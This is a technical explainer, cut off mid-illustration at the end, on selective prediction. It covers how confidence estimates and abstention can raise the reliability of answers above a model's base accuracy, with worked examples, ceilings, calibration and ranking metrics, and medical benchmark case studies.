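# How far confidence estimates and abstention can raise reliability above a model's own accuracy

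## What does it mean for a model to answer only when it is confident?

A machine-learning model usually returns an answer for every case, even when the answer is little better than a guess. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that this is a drawback where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis. One remedy is *selective prediction*, in which the system gives each answer a confidence score and releases only the answers that score above a threshold. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, the released answers are right more often than the model is overall.

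The *base model* produces the answers, and its *base accuracy*, p, is the share of cases it answers correctly when it answers all of them. A *confidence estimator* is any rule that scores each answer without changing it. Correct answers should get higher scores. The score may be a probability the model already computes, a percentage that a language model states in words, or the output of a separate program. *Abstention* means withholding an answer, and *deferral* is abstention that passes the case to a person or another system.

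*Coverage*, c, is the share of all cases that the system answers. *Selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct, and *selective risk* is the share that are wrong. Each application has an *error tolerance*, α, which is the highest acceptable selective risk, so its target accuracy is 1 − α.

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for withholding an answer. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot determine the right answer in some region of the data, either because the inputs do not settle it (two patients have identical test results, but only one is ill) or because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. Novelty rejection applies to cases unlike anything in the training data, such as readings from a broken sensor. More training data of the same kind often does not resolve ambiguity, which is one reason to abstain.

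Their survey also sorts systems by where they decide to abstain. The decision can come from a filter in front of the model, a check on the model's output, or an extra output that the model learns along with its ordinary ones. The first two leave the base model unchanged. Learning the extra output jointly can also change the model's answers, so a gain in selective accuracy may come partly from better answers and partly from better selection.

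### From character recognition to selective classification

The idea of answering only when confident began with machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a recogniser for characters blurred by worn printing or by noise in the reading device, with one channel for each character and one more for rejection. Chow treated the design as a problem in statistical decision theory, with weights on errors, rejections and correct readings. The paper also gives a second criterion that needs no weights, which is to minimise the error rate at a fixed rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives an optimum rule for when to reject and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. By then engineers were already reporting both rates together. Casey and Nagy (1966), for example, reported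 1% error with 7% rejects on Chinese characters.

Chow assumed that the designer knows the statistics of the characters and the noise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what is possible when the system has to learn from a finite sample. They define a selective classifier as a pair: a classifier f, and a selection function g that accepts or rejects each case. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, and risk is the average loss on the accepted ones:

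risk(f, g) = E[loss × g] / E[g]

Dividing by E[g] means that rejected cases don't count toward the risk. A system can therefore reach zero risk by rejecting everything, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note, so a risk figure is nearly worthless without its coverage. They also proved that for some distributions of cases, a learner restricted to straight-line boundaries must reject everything to be certain of making no errors, even when the data has no noise and a perfect rule exists.

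Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the framework to modern image classifiers. They took an already trained network, added a confidence score, and had the system output "don't know" when the score fell below a threshold.

### Ten cases and a threshold

Suppose a base model answers ten cases, seven correctly, and a confidence estimator scores each answer. The table below lists these invented cases from the highest score to the lowest. The last two columns show the results of setting the threshold at each row's score, so that the system answers that case and every case above it.

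| Case | Confidence | Base model's answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 10% | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 2 | 0.95 | correct | 20% | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 3 | 0.90 | correct | 30% | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 4 | 0.85 | wrong | 40% | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 5 | 0.81 | correct | 50% | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 6 | 0.78 | correct | 60% | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 7 | 0.72 | correct | 70% | 6 of 7 (86%) |
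| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| 9 | 0.60 | correct | 90% | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| 10 | 0.44 | wrong | 100% | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The *accuracy-coverage curve* plots selective accuracy against coverage. Here it stays at 100% for the first three cases, then drops to 75% when the threshold admits case 4, a confident error. Three correct answers in a row raise it to 86%. Case 8 lowers it again, case 9 raises it slightly, and the curve ends at 70%. It must end at the base accuracy, whatever the confidence scores are, because at full coverage the system answers every case.

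The curve zigzags because there are only ten cases. With thousands of cases and a useful score, it would fall fairly smoothly from left to right. The perfect start may also be luck, since a random ordering of these ten cases would put correct answers in the top three places 29% of the time.

A user can choose a point on the curve in two ways, both set out in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). One is to cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, and the other is to set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk. A clinic that tolerates an error rate of 15% could use the threshold of 0.72 and have seven of the ten cases answered. If it lowered its tolerance to 10%, coverage would fall to three cases, because every threshold in the table with higher coverage has an error rate above 10%. Another clinic might have enough staff for only three deferred cases in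 ten. It would then have to set coverage at 70% and accept a risk of about 14%.

### Why both numbers matter when errors are costly

If we scale the table up to 1,000 patients, the system answers 700 cases at the threshold of 0.72 and gets 100 of them wrong. It passes the other 300 to clinicians, although the base model had the right answer in 100 of those. At the threshold of 0.90, the system makes no errors on the 300 cases it answers, but clinicians have 700 to work through, including 400 that the base model had right. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how serious a missed diagnosis is and how many clinicians there are.

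*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) describes the two ways an inaccurate confidence score does harm in a hospital. An overconfident model gives wrong answers it should have withheld, which risks missed or delayed diagnoses, while an underconfident one sends clinicians work it could have done. Selective accuracy reflects only the first problem, so a developer who reports it alone can make almost any system look safe by having it answer fewer questions.

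Withholding an answer never creates a correct one. The base model gives seven correct answers per ten questions at full coverage and six at the threshold of 0.72. Accuracy on the answered questions rises from 70% to 86% only because the model withholds a larger share of its errors than of its correct answers. Selective accuracy excludes the withheld cases, whose outcomes depend on whoever takes them over.

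### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It can have good *ranking*, or discrimination, meaning that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. It can also have good *calibration*, meaning that its values match actual accuracy; for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes this as the difference between knowing which particular answers are wrong and knowing the average error rate.

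The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often you would win that bet, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The ten cases include seven correct answers and three wrong ones, which make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Among the wrong answers, case 4 scores below three of the correct ones, case 8 below six, and case 10 below all seven. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 3 + 6 + 7 = 16 pairs, so AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

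For calibration the common summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If we split the table into two bins of five, the top five answers have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The bottom five have an average confidence of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.04. ECE is the mean of the two gaps, 0.07, and the confidence scores are a little too high in both bins. The result depends on the binning. Ten bins of one case each would give an ECE of 0.32 on the same data, so ECE figures from small samples need some care.

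Halving every score takes case 1 from 0.99 to 0.495 and case 10 from 0.44 to 0.22, but the ranking stays the same. The average confidences fall to 0.45 and 0.32 while the accuracies remain 0.80 and 0.60, so ECE rises from 0.07 to 0.315. AUROC stays at 0.76. The accuracy-coverage curve doesn't change either, because a threshold of 0.36 now accepts the same seven cases that 0.72 accepted before. But if a user keeps the old threshold of 0.72, the system will answer nothing.

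Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that if every answer gets a confidence equal to the base accuracy, ECE is zero, but correct and incorrect answers have identical scores. If all ten answers here get 0.70, AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold can only accept all ten or none.

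Selection, then, depends on how the score ranks the answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote in 2017 that an ideal score for their purposes needs to rank cases coherently but need not be a true probability. Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show how much the ranking matters. When the system answered 60% of cases, scoring each answer by the network's highest class probability gave an error rate of 10%. Another score, based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network, gave more than 20%.

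Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested recalibration on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It consistently improved ECE but left selective performance largely unchanged. They add that it can reorder cases slightly, because the top probability depends on all the rival classes, and a case with one close rival responds differently from a case with many distant ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* lists temperature scaling among the rescalings that leave AUROC unchanged, which is true for a single score but only approximately true for a classifier with many classes.

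*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same separation in openly available language models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, but their expected calibration error (ECE) remained high.

Papers disagree about whether ranking matters more than calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment because it ignores the numerical values of the confidence scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for the same reason, since the confidence that a language model states in words is often on the wrong scale. The two papers have different uses of confidence in mind. A doctor who reads "90% confident" on a screen needs that number to be accurate. A system that only sorts cases into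 answered and deferred can set its threshold from past cases with known answers, so a wrong scale does no harm.

Halving every score preserves the ranking, but halving only some of them can change it, which is why Lechuga López and colleagues call calibration a core requirement for selective prediction. Suppose cases 1 to 3 come from a group of patients whose scores are half what they should be, while the other scores are unaffected. These three cases drop from the top of the table to just above case 10. The confident error in case 4 now ranks first, and AUROC falls from 0.76 to 10/21, or 0.48, slightly worse than chance. When one threshold covers all groups, miscalibration that differs between them becomes a ranking error. Lechuga López and colleagues found this uneven miscalibration in their intensive-care data, and it was worst for the under-represented conditions.

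Medical papers also use AUROC to measure how well a model separates patients who have a condition from patients who do not, as with the 0.739 that Lechuga López and colleagues report for one of their models. That figure cannot replace the AUROC that matters for abstention, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Even with a well-calibrated score, a model can have to withhold many correct answers to become more reliable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a model with a 25% error rate and a calibrated score whose AUROC is 0.71, not far below that of the ten-case table. Cutting the error rate among the answers given to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 100 cases, the model still gives 36 of its 75 correct answers, along with about two wrong ones, and leaves the other 62 cases to someone else.

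Part of such a loss comes from the base model and part from the score. In the ten-case table, a perfect score would have ranked the seven correct answers first and reached 100% accuracy at 70% coverage, where the actual score reached 86%. Beyond 70% coverage, even a perfect score would have let errors in, because no correct answers remained. How far abstention can raise reliability therefore depends on how many correct answers the base model produces and how well the score ranks them above the errors.

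## What limit does the base model's accuracy set?

Suppose a base model answers N cases and gets pN of them right. A system that releases only a share c of those answers releases cN of them. The correct answers among them cannot outnumber cN, because there are only cN answers, and they cannot outnumber pN, because the base model produced no others. Dividing both limits by cN gives

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

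The *hindsight ceiling* is the accuracy reached at each coverage level by releasing every correct answer before any wrong one, which would require knowing in advance which answers were correct. Rabanser and Papernot call this curve the perfect-ordering upper bound. In the ten-case table, where p is 0.7, the ceiling at 80% coverage is 7/8, or 87.5%, and the actual score reached 75%.

| Base accuracy | Ceiling at 25% coverage | at 50% | at 75% | at 100% |
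|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 80% | 53% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The same inequality limits coverage when the error tolerance is fixed. A use with tolerance α needs a selective accuracy of at least 1 − α, so

c ≤ p/(1 − α)

| Base accuracy | Highest coverage at 20% tolerance | at 10% | at 5% | at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 44% | 42% | 40% |
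| 0.6 | 75% | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 91% |

A model with a base accuracy of 0.6 must therefore withhold at least 37% of cases to meet a 5% tolerance, however good its confidence score is. For the same model, tightening the tolerance from 10% to 1% lowers a hindsight selector's coverage by only six points, because the selector just has to drop the few errors it still let through, and its coverage never falls below p. With a real confidence score, the loss of coverage can be far larger, as the ten-case table showed.

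At low coverage, the base model's accuracy hardly limits reliability. A model that is right on 5% of cases could in principle answer only those cases and make no errors, so the ceiling is 100% for any accuracy p above zero as long as coverage is at or below p. The ceiling matters only when a use also requires a certain volume of answers. Most uses do, since a diagnostic aid that gives an answer for only one patient in a thousand, for example, saves little work.

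### A feasibility test on rare diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned the inequality into a test to run before comparing confidence estimators. To reach a target accuracy of 1 − α at coverage c, a model needs p ≥ (1 − α)c. If p is lower, there are too few correct answers to meet the target, and rescoring the same answers cannot add more. The developer then needs a more accurate model, a longer list of candidate answers or a looser target.

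They applied the test to rare-disease diagnosis, using Phenopacket Store, a collection of 10,374 published patient cases. Each case includes coded findings, such as seizures or short stature, and a confirmed diagnosis. From a sample of 2,000 cases, they separated 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than ten people in a million, from patients with less-rare diseases. Each language model received a patient's findings and returned up to five ranked diagnoses, with a confidence for each. Base accuracy here is top-1 recall, the share of patients whose confirmed diagnosis the model ranked first.

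| System | Top-1 recall, less-rare | Top-1 recall, ultra-rare | Hindsight ceiling at 10% coverage, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 46% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |

The eight small open-weight models in the study, which a hospital could run on its own machines, reached at most 4.6% accuracy on ultra-rare diseases. Their selective accuracy at 10% coverage could therefore be at most 46%, so none of them could meet a 50% target. Three of five medically specialised models could not meet it either.

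A good confidence score helps little when the model is rarely right, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B was on ultra-rare diseases. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.9. But many of its scores were tied, so even the strictest usable threshold released answers for 16% of cases, and only 16% of those answers were correct. A selector that already knew which answers were correct would have reached only 27% at the same coverage.

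Llama-3.1-8B narrowly fails the test. Its recall of 4.6% is about 43 correct answers in 939 cases, and 47 would have passed. If success means including the correct diagnosis anywhere among the five suggestions, p becomes top-5 recall, Llama's p rises to 8.4%, and the test rules out only four of the eight small models.

The three configurations that Jiang and colleagues class as frontier models, all versions of DeepSeek-V4, had a top-1 recall of 15.8% to 22.4%. The cap no longer limits them at 10% coverage, but at 50% coverage it would hold even the best of them to at most 45%. All three reached the 50% target at 10% coverage when the researchers broke ties in confidence in the models' favour, but only one did when they broke ties at random.

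### A feasible target that the confidence score misses

Passing the test shows only that the correct answers exist. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has an accuracy ceiling of 100% at coverages of 2% to 3%, but only 11% of its most confident answers at those coverages were correct.

A clearer case is Exomiser, a program that clinicians use to rank the genes that might explain a patient's condition. Jiang and colleagues ran it on the patients' findings alone, without the genetic data it normally uses. It ranked the right gene first in 13.3% of the 939 ultra-rare cases, so a selector that knew which answers were correct could have filled a 10% quota without any errors.

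Exomiser's top score could not define such a quota because 228 cases shared the highest score. Depending on how the researchers ordered those ties, the selected 10% of cases were between 0% and 4.3% correct. They then ranked the cases by the *margin*, the difference between the scores of the first and second candidates. The 10% with the largest margins were correct 29.0% of the time, with an interval of 17.7% to 42.7%.

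Selecting answers by the margin raised accuracy 15.7 percentage points above the base accuracy, while a hindsight selector would have raised it 86.7 points. The margin therefore captured about 18% of the possible gain, with an interval of 5% to 34%. Roughly 27 of the 94 released answers were correct, although Exomiser had ranked the right gene first for about 125 patients.

The margin works better than the top score because of how such programs build their scores. Write the score of candidate d for patient x as

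s(d | x) = b(x) + r(d | x)

where b(x) is a level that all candidates for that patient share and r(d | x) is what distinguishes them. A patient with many recorded findings collects points for almost every disease, which raises b(x) without making the first candidate any more likely to be right. The top score contains b(x). The margin does not, because the subtraction cancels it:

[b(x) + r₁] − [b(x) + r₂] = r₁ − r₂

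Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation on a retriever they built, which compares a patient's findings with published disease profiles. It was right on 25.4% of 4,780 ultra-rare cases. At 10% coverage, selecting cases by top score gave 45.8% accuracy, and selecting them by margin gave 81.0%. Subtracting an estimate of the shared level from the top score raised its accuracy to 80.3%, although they tuned that estimate after seeing the results. Switching from the top score to the margin raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 27% to 75%, with the same answers and the same ceiling.

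The retriever's absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison. One curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and also contributed a large part of the disease profiles, so the program may have been matching patients against profiles based on those same patients. When the researchers removed every profile entry supported by the patient's own publication, base accuracy fell to 5.2%. That is just above the 5% needed for 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, but selecting cases by the margin gave 12.3% accuracy at that coverage.

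The margin also has drawbacks. It grows with the number of recorded findings, and none of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two findings ever had an answer released, although the retriever was nearly as accurate for them (19.4%) as for patients with eight to eleven (24.0%). The margin also discards the shared level of the scores, which can help determine whether the list contains a correct candidate at all. On SciFact, a task of finding research abstracts that bear on a scientific claim, the margin was a better indicator than the top score of whether the first abstract was relevant, but a worse indicator of whether any relevant abstract remained after the researchers had deleted some.

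A developer also cannot choose between the two scores from the scores alone. Jiang and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical worlds in which the system produces the same scores and is right half the time. In the first world, the answer is correct whenever the margin is above its median. In the second, it is correct whenever the top score is above its own median. At 50% coverage, the margin gives 100% accuracy in the first world and 50% in the second. The developer needs cases with known answers to tell which world applies.

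### The attainable ceiling

A hindsight selector uses information that nobody has when the decision is made. Some errors are impossible to foresee. When two patients have identical test results but only one is ill, no confidence score can tell which of them the model has got wrong. What a score could do at best is estimate the probability that the answer is correct, given everything it can see:

q(x) = Pr(answer is correct | information x)

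Ranking cases by the true value of q gives the *attainable ceiling*, because no other ranking does better. Suppose a system answers a case with q = 0.6 and withholds an answer on one with q = 0.8. Swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and adds 0.2 to the expected number of correct answers. When no such swap remains, the system is answering the cases with the highest q. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves this for any fixed model. It also proves the result for errors of unequal weight, using expected loss instead of the probability of error. If several cases tie at the cut-off, the optimal rule accepts a random share of them.

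If a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of half its cases and a 0.5 chance on each of the other half, its overall accuracy p is 0.7. At 50% coverage the hindsight ceiling is 100%, because the model is right on more cases than it has to answer. But the best possible ranking can only select the easier half, which gives 90% accuracy. At 75% coverage the model must also answer half of the harder cases, and accuracy drops to (0.45 + 0.125)/0.75, or 77%, compared with a hindsight ceiling of 93%.

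The two ceilings differ most when the tolerance for error is strict. At a target accuracy of 95%, the hindsight ceiling allows 74% coverage, but the attainable coverage is zero because the model is right at most 90% of the time in any group of cases the score can identify. A hindsight ceiling of 100% at low coverage therefore doesn't show that such accuracy is achievable there.

The attainable ceiling depends on both the model and the information available to the confidence estimator. For example, a laboratory result available to the estimator but not the base model might split the harder half of cases into two equal groups, one with a 0.9 chance of a correct answer and one with a 0.1 chance. The answers wouldn't change and p would still be 0.7, but three quarters of all cases would now have a 0.9 chance of a correct answer.

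| Coverage | Hindsight ceiling | Attainable ceiling | Attainable ceiling with the laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 93% | 77% | 90% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Extra information cannot lower this curve, because an estimator can ignore it. An estimator that could not distinguish the two original halves would give 70% accuracy at every coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot studied how unpredictability in the data lowers real accuracy-coverage curves. They trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points and added noise until the crescents overlapped. They also compared CIFAR photographs by how much human labellers disagreed about them. In both experiments, the curve was lower when the data were noisier. The gap between a real curve and the hindsight ceiling therefore includes both errors that nobody could have predicted and errors that a better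 score would have caught, and separating the two takes further measurement.

### Chow's rule

The ceilings describe what is possible at each coverage without saying which coverage to choose. If the costs are known, Chow's rule settles it case by case. Let a wrong answer cost C_e, a withheld one C_r and a correct one nothing. Answering a case with probability q of being correct has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_e, and withholding it costs C_r. The system should withhold the answer when

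(1 − q)C_e > C_r, that is, when q < 1 − C_r/C_e

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a yes-or-no question with a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains. Only the probability's position relative to these thresholds matters, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If a missed diagnosis is penalized 20 times as heavily as a clinician's review, the threshold is 0.95.

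Hendrickx and colleagues note that when the penalty for abstaining is above a certain level, answering every question results in a lower total penalty. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always picks the likelier answer has at most a 0.5 probability of being wrong, so abstaining cannot reduce the expected penalty if it is penalized more than half as much as an error.

A case exactly at the threshold has a C_r/C_e probability of being wrong. If the designer tightens the threshold slightly, the same share of the newly withheld answers would have been wrong. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* adds up these small steps to derive the error rate from the rejection rate alone. This requires no labelled cases, but the probabilities must be correct.

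Franc and colleagues show that minimising total cost, capping the selective risk and setting a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold. The threshold can differ, however, and this matters to individual patients. In the example with two halves, if errors cost five times as much as rejections, Chow's threshold is 0.8 and the system answers only the easier half. If we instead cap the selective risk at 20%, the target accuracy is again 0.8, but it applies to the average over answered cases. The easier half exceeds that target by ten percentage points, so a system that maximises coverage will also answer a third of the harder cases. It then covers 67% of patients and meets its target exactly, but for a quarter of the patients it answers, its predictions are right only half the time.

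Both kinds of rule assume that the true q is known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports results on remote-sensing images.

### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these limits are calculated from a count of correct answers, so they depend on the reference labels used for grading. If a share e of those labels is wrong at random, and the model's mistakes never match the wrong labels, a model with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy of p(1 − e). A model with 90% true accuracy, graded against labels with 10% errors, appears to be 81% accurate. Its highest coverage at a 5% error tolerance appears to be 85%, when it is really 95%.

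Label errors distort the attainable ceiling more. Even if the system releases only truly correct answers, one in ten will disagree with its label. Selective accuracy then appears to stay at 90% however far coverage falls, so a 5% error tolerance looks impossible. The measured ceiling can also be too high if the labels and the model share a mistake, as may happen when another language model helped write the labels.

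The effect can be large, as in MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark that asks models to compute clinical scores, such as stroke risk, from a patient's notes. GPT-4 extracted the values behind the benchmark's reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five runs of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recompute each score without seeing the original label, and kept a result when at least four runs agreed or nearly agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or asked for a score that could not be computed from the notes. In one case GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin.

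Four frontier models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, which understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 points. At 80% coverage, the best of these scores gives a hindsight ceiling of 87%, which is the accuracy the model would reach if it abstained on its wrong answers first. Adding the smallest correction, 16 points, raises the model's accuracy to about 85% and the ceiling to 100%. A hospital that required 95% accuracy at that coverage would therefore have rejected the model because of errors in the labels.

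The corrected labels may also be wrong. Physicians reviewed 50 cases, with one physician per case, and agreed with the corrected labels on 37 and the original labels on 10. Ye and colleagues chose cases where the two sets of labels differed most, so these figures do not represent the whole benchmark. They also note that clinicians make calculation errors and disagree on ambiguous cases. If two competent doctors disagreed on one patient in ten, a model that always matched the first doctor would score 90% against the second doctor's answers.

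Other medical benchmarks have similar faults. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, one emergency physician reviewed 241 reference answers and rated 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. The errors clustered by type of question. More than half the reference answers about patients' medical history were wrong, mostly because "history of" a condition was taken to mean in the labelling that the condition was over. Clustered errors are especially misleading when evaluating abstention, because a confidence score that is rightly high on those questions will look unreliable. Physicians who reviewed questions for *Medmarks* (2026) found some that referred to a missing electrocardiogram or photograph. A model can match the reference answer to such a question only by luck or by having memorized it, so the right response is to abstain.

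The rare-disease result also depends on grading. The language models wrote disease names as free text, and a matching program linked each name to a catalogue entry. When Jiang and colleagues tested that program on alternative names for ultra-rare diseases, it found the right entry only 39.6% of the time. To show that the best small model would still trail their retriever, they made a deliberately over-generous correction by assuming that the program had lost correct answers at the same rate in the main experiment. This raises the model from 4.6% to 11.6%, which removes the cap at 10% coverage. The same correction would still leave four of the other seven models below the 5% that the target requires.

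## How much of the ceiling does an estimator capture, and what determines it?

In the ten-case example, answering seven cases instead of ten raised accuracy from 70% to 86%, and a selector with hindsight would have reached 100%. The confidence score therefore achieved about half of the possible gain. In general, at coverage c,

share captured = (selective accuracy − p) / (min(1, p/c) − p)

which here is 0.157/0.3, or 52%. A random ordering captures nothing on average, and a score that ranks errors first gets a negative share.

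The share depends heavily on the coverage. On the same ten cases it is 100% at 30% coverage, 17% at 40% and 29% at 80%. At 90% coverage it is 100% again, because the nine answers kept include two errors, the fewest possible. A developer who reports the share at only one coverage can easily pick one that makes the estimator look good.

A user with a fixed error tolerance can instead divide the system's coverage at that tolerance by the most that the base model allows, which is p/(1 − α) or 1, whichever is smaller. At a 15% tolerance the ten-case system answers 70% of cases out of a possible 82%, a share of 85%. At a 10% tolerance it answers 30% out of a possible 78%, a share of 39%. This share is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it applies only to the chosen tolerance, and in a small sample one answer can change it a lot. If the answer to case 4 had been correct, the system could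 have answered seven cases at the 10% tolerance instead of three.

### Summaries of the whole curve

To avoid choosing a single coverage, researchers often report the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the average selective risk across all coverage levels. Lower is better, and the ten cases have an AURC of 0.153. A random score gives the same risk at every coverage, so its AURC is 1 − p. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 0.10 even with a worthless score, which is better than the ten-case model gets with a useful one.

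*Excess AURC* (E-AURC) subtracts the AURC of a hindsight selector, which is 0.065 for the ten cases and leaves 0.088. It is the area between the hindsight ceiling and the real curve. The subtraction is meant to remove the advantage of accurate models, but it removes only part of it. For a random score, the area is

∫₀ᵖ (1 − p) dc + ∫ₚ¹ (p/c − p) dc = −p ln p

Ranking answers at random gives an expected E-AURC of 0.31 when the model's accuracy p is 0.6 and 0.095 when p is 0.9. An E-AURC of 0.09 is therefore a good result for the first model but almost no better than chance for the second.

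The *prediction-rejection ratio* corrects for this by dividing the area a score gains over random ordering by the area a hindsight selector gains. The result is the share captured, measured in area. For the ten cases, random ordering has an expected E-AURC of 0.235, so the ratio is (0.235 − 0.088)/0.235, or 62%. The ratio still doesn't show where on the curve the gain lies, and a clinic that needs 95% accuracy can't use gains at 80%.

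All three measures weight the top of the ranking heavily. A wrong answer in first place raises the risk at every coverage level, and with ten cases it adds 29 times as much to AURC as a wrong answer in last place. Rabanser and Papernot mention AUGRC, a measure Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024 that reduces this bias by multiplying the risk by coverage. It counts errors as a share of all cases, not just those answered, so with ten cases an error in first place adds ten times as much as one in last place.

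AUGRC turns out to be a rescaled AUROC. Averaging over thresholds amounts to drawing one case at random as the cut-off and asking whether another random case is wrong and ranks above it. If both are wrong, this happens half the time, and if the cut-off case is correct, it happens with probability 1 − AUROC. With many cases, then,

AUGRC = (1 − p)²/2 + p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC)

For a given base model, AUGRC ranks confidence scores in the same order as AUROC. The prediction-rejection ratio on the generalized risk-coverage curve is 2 × AUROC − 1. For the ten cases, this is 52%, compared with 62% on the ordinary curve, so a reported ratio means little unless the paper says which curve it used.

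### How selective the score has to be

None of these summaries shows directly whether a score can reach a given target. For that, let a be the share of correct answers that the system accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all cases, pa are accepted and correct, and (1 − p)b are accepted and wrong, so

selective accuracy = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Requiring this to be at least 1 − α and rearranging gives

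a/b ≥ [(1 − α)/α] × [(1 − p)/p]

The formula is easier to read in odds. A model with 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right, and a 90% target means odds of 9 to 1. The score has to multiply the odds by six, so the share of correct answers it accepts must be six times the share of wrong answers it accepts. A 99% target means odds of 99 to 1, so the ratio must be 66.

| Base accuracy | Ratio needed for 90% | for 95% | for 99% |
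|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 148.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 12.7 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 11 |

The requirement is exact and holds for any distribution of scores. Doctors judge diagnostic tests by the same quantity, which they call the positive likelihood ratio. Here the test is the confidence score, and the condition it detects is a correct answer.

A system that just meets its target covers a share of cases equal to the model's accuracy times the share of correct answers accepted, divided by the target, or pa/(1 − α). If the model is 60% accurate, the target is 90%, and the system accepts half the correct answers, it covers 33% of cases and can accept at most one in twelve of the wrong answers.

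Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, worked out which score does best by this standard. They treat each case as a test between two hypotheses, that the answer is correct and that it is wrong, and apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the model answers correctly and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers ranks cases by p_c(x)/p_w(x). This is the ranking behind the attainable ceiling, since by Bayes' rule

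q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [p_c(x)/p_w(x)]

The acceptance ratio a/b of any group of cases cannot exceed the highest value of p_c/p_w within that group. If p_c/p_w is below six for every case, no threshold can raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, even at very low coverage.

### An illustration with two bell curves

The coverage possible at a given AUROC depends on the shape of the score distributions. In a rough model, the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of correct answers follow the same distribution shifted up by d. AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a shift of 0.95, and 0.90 to 1.81.

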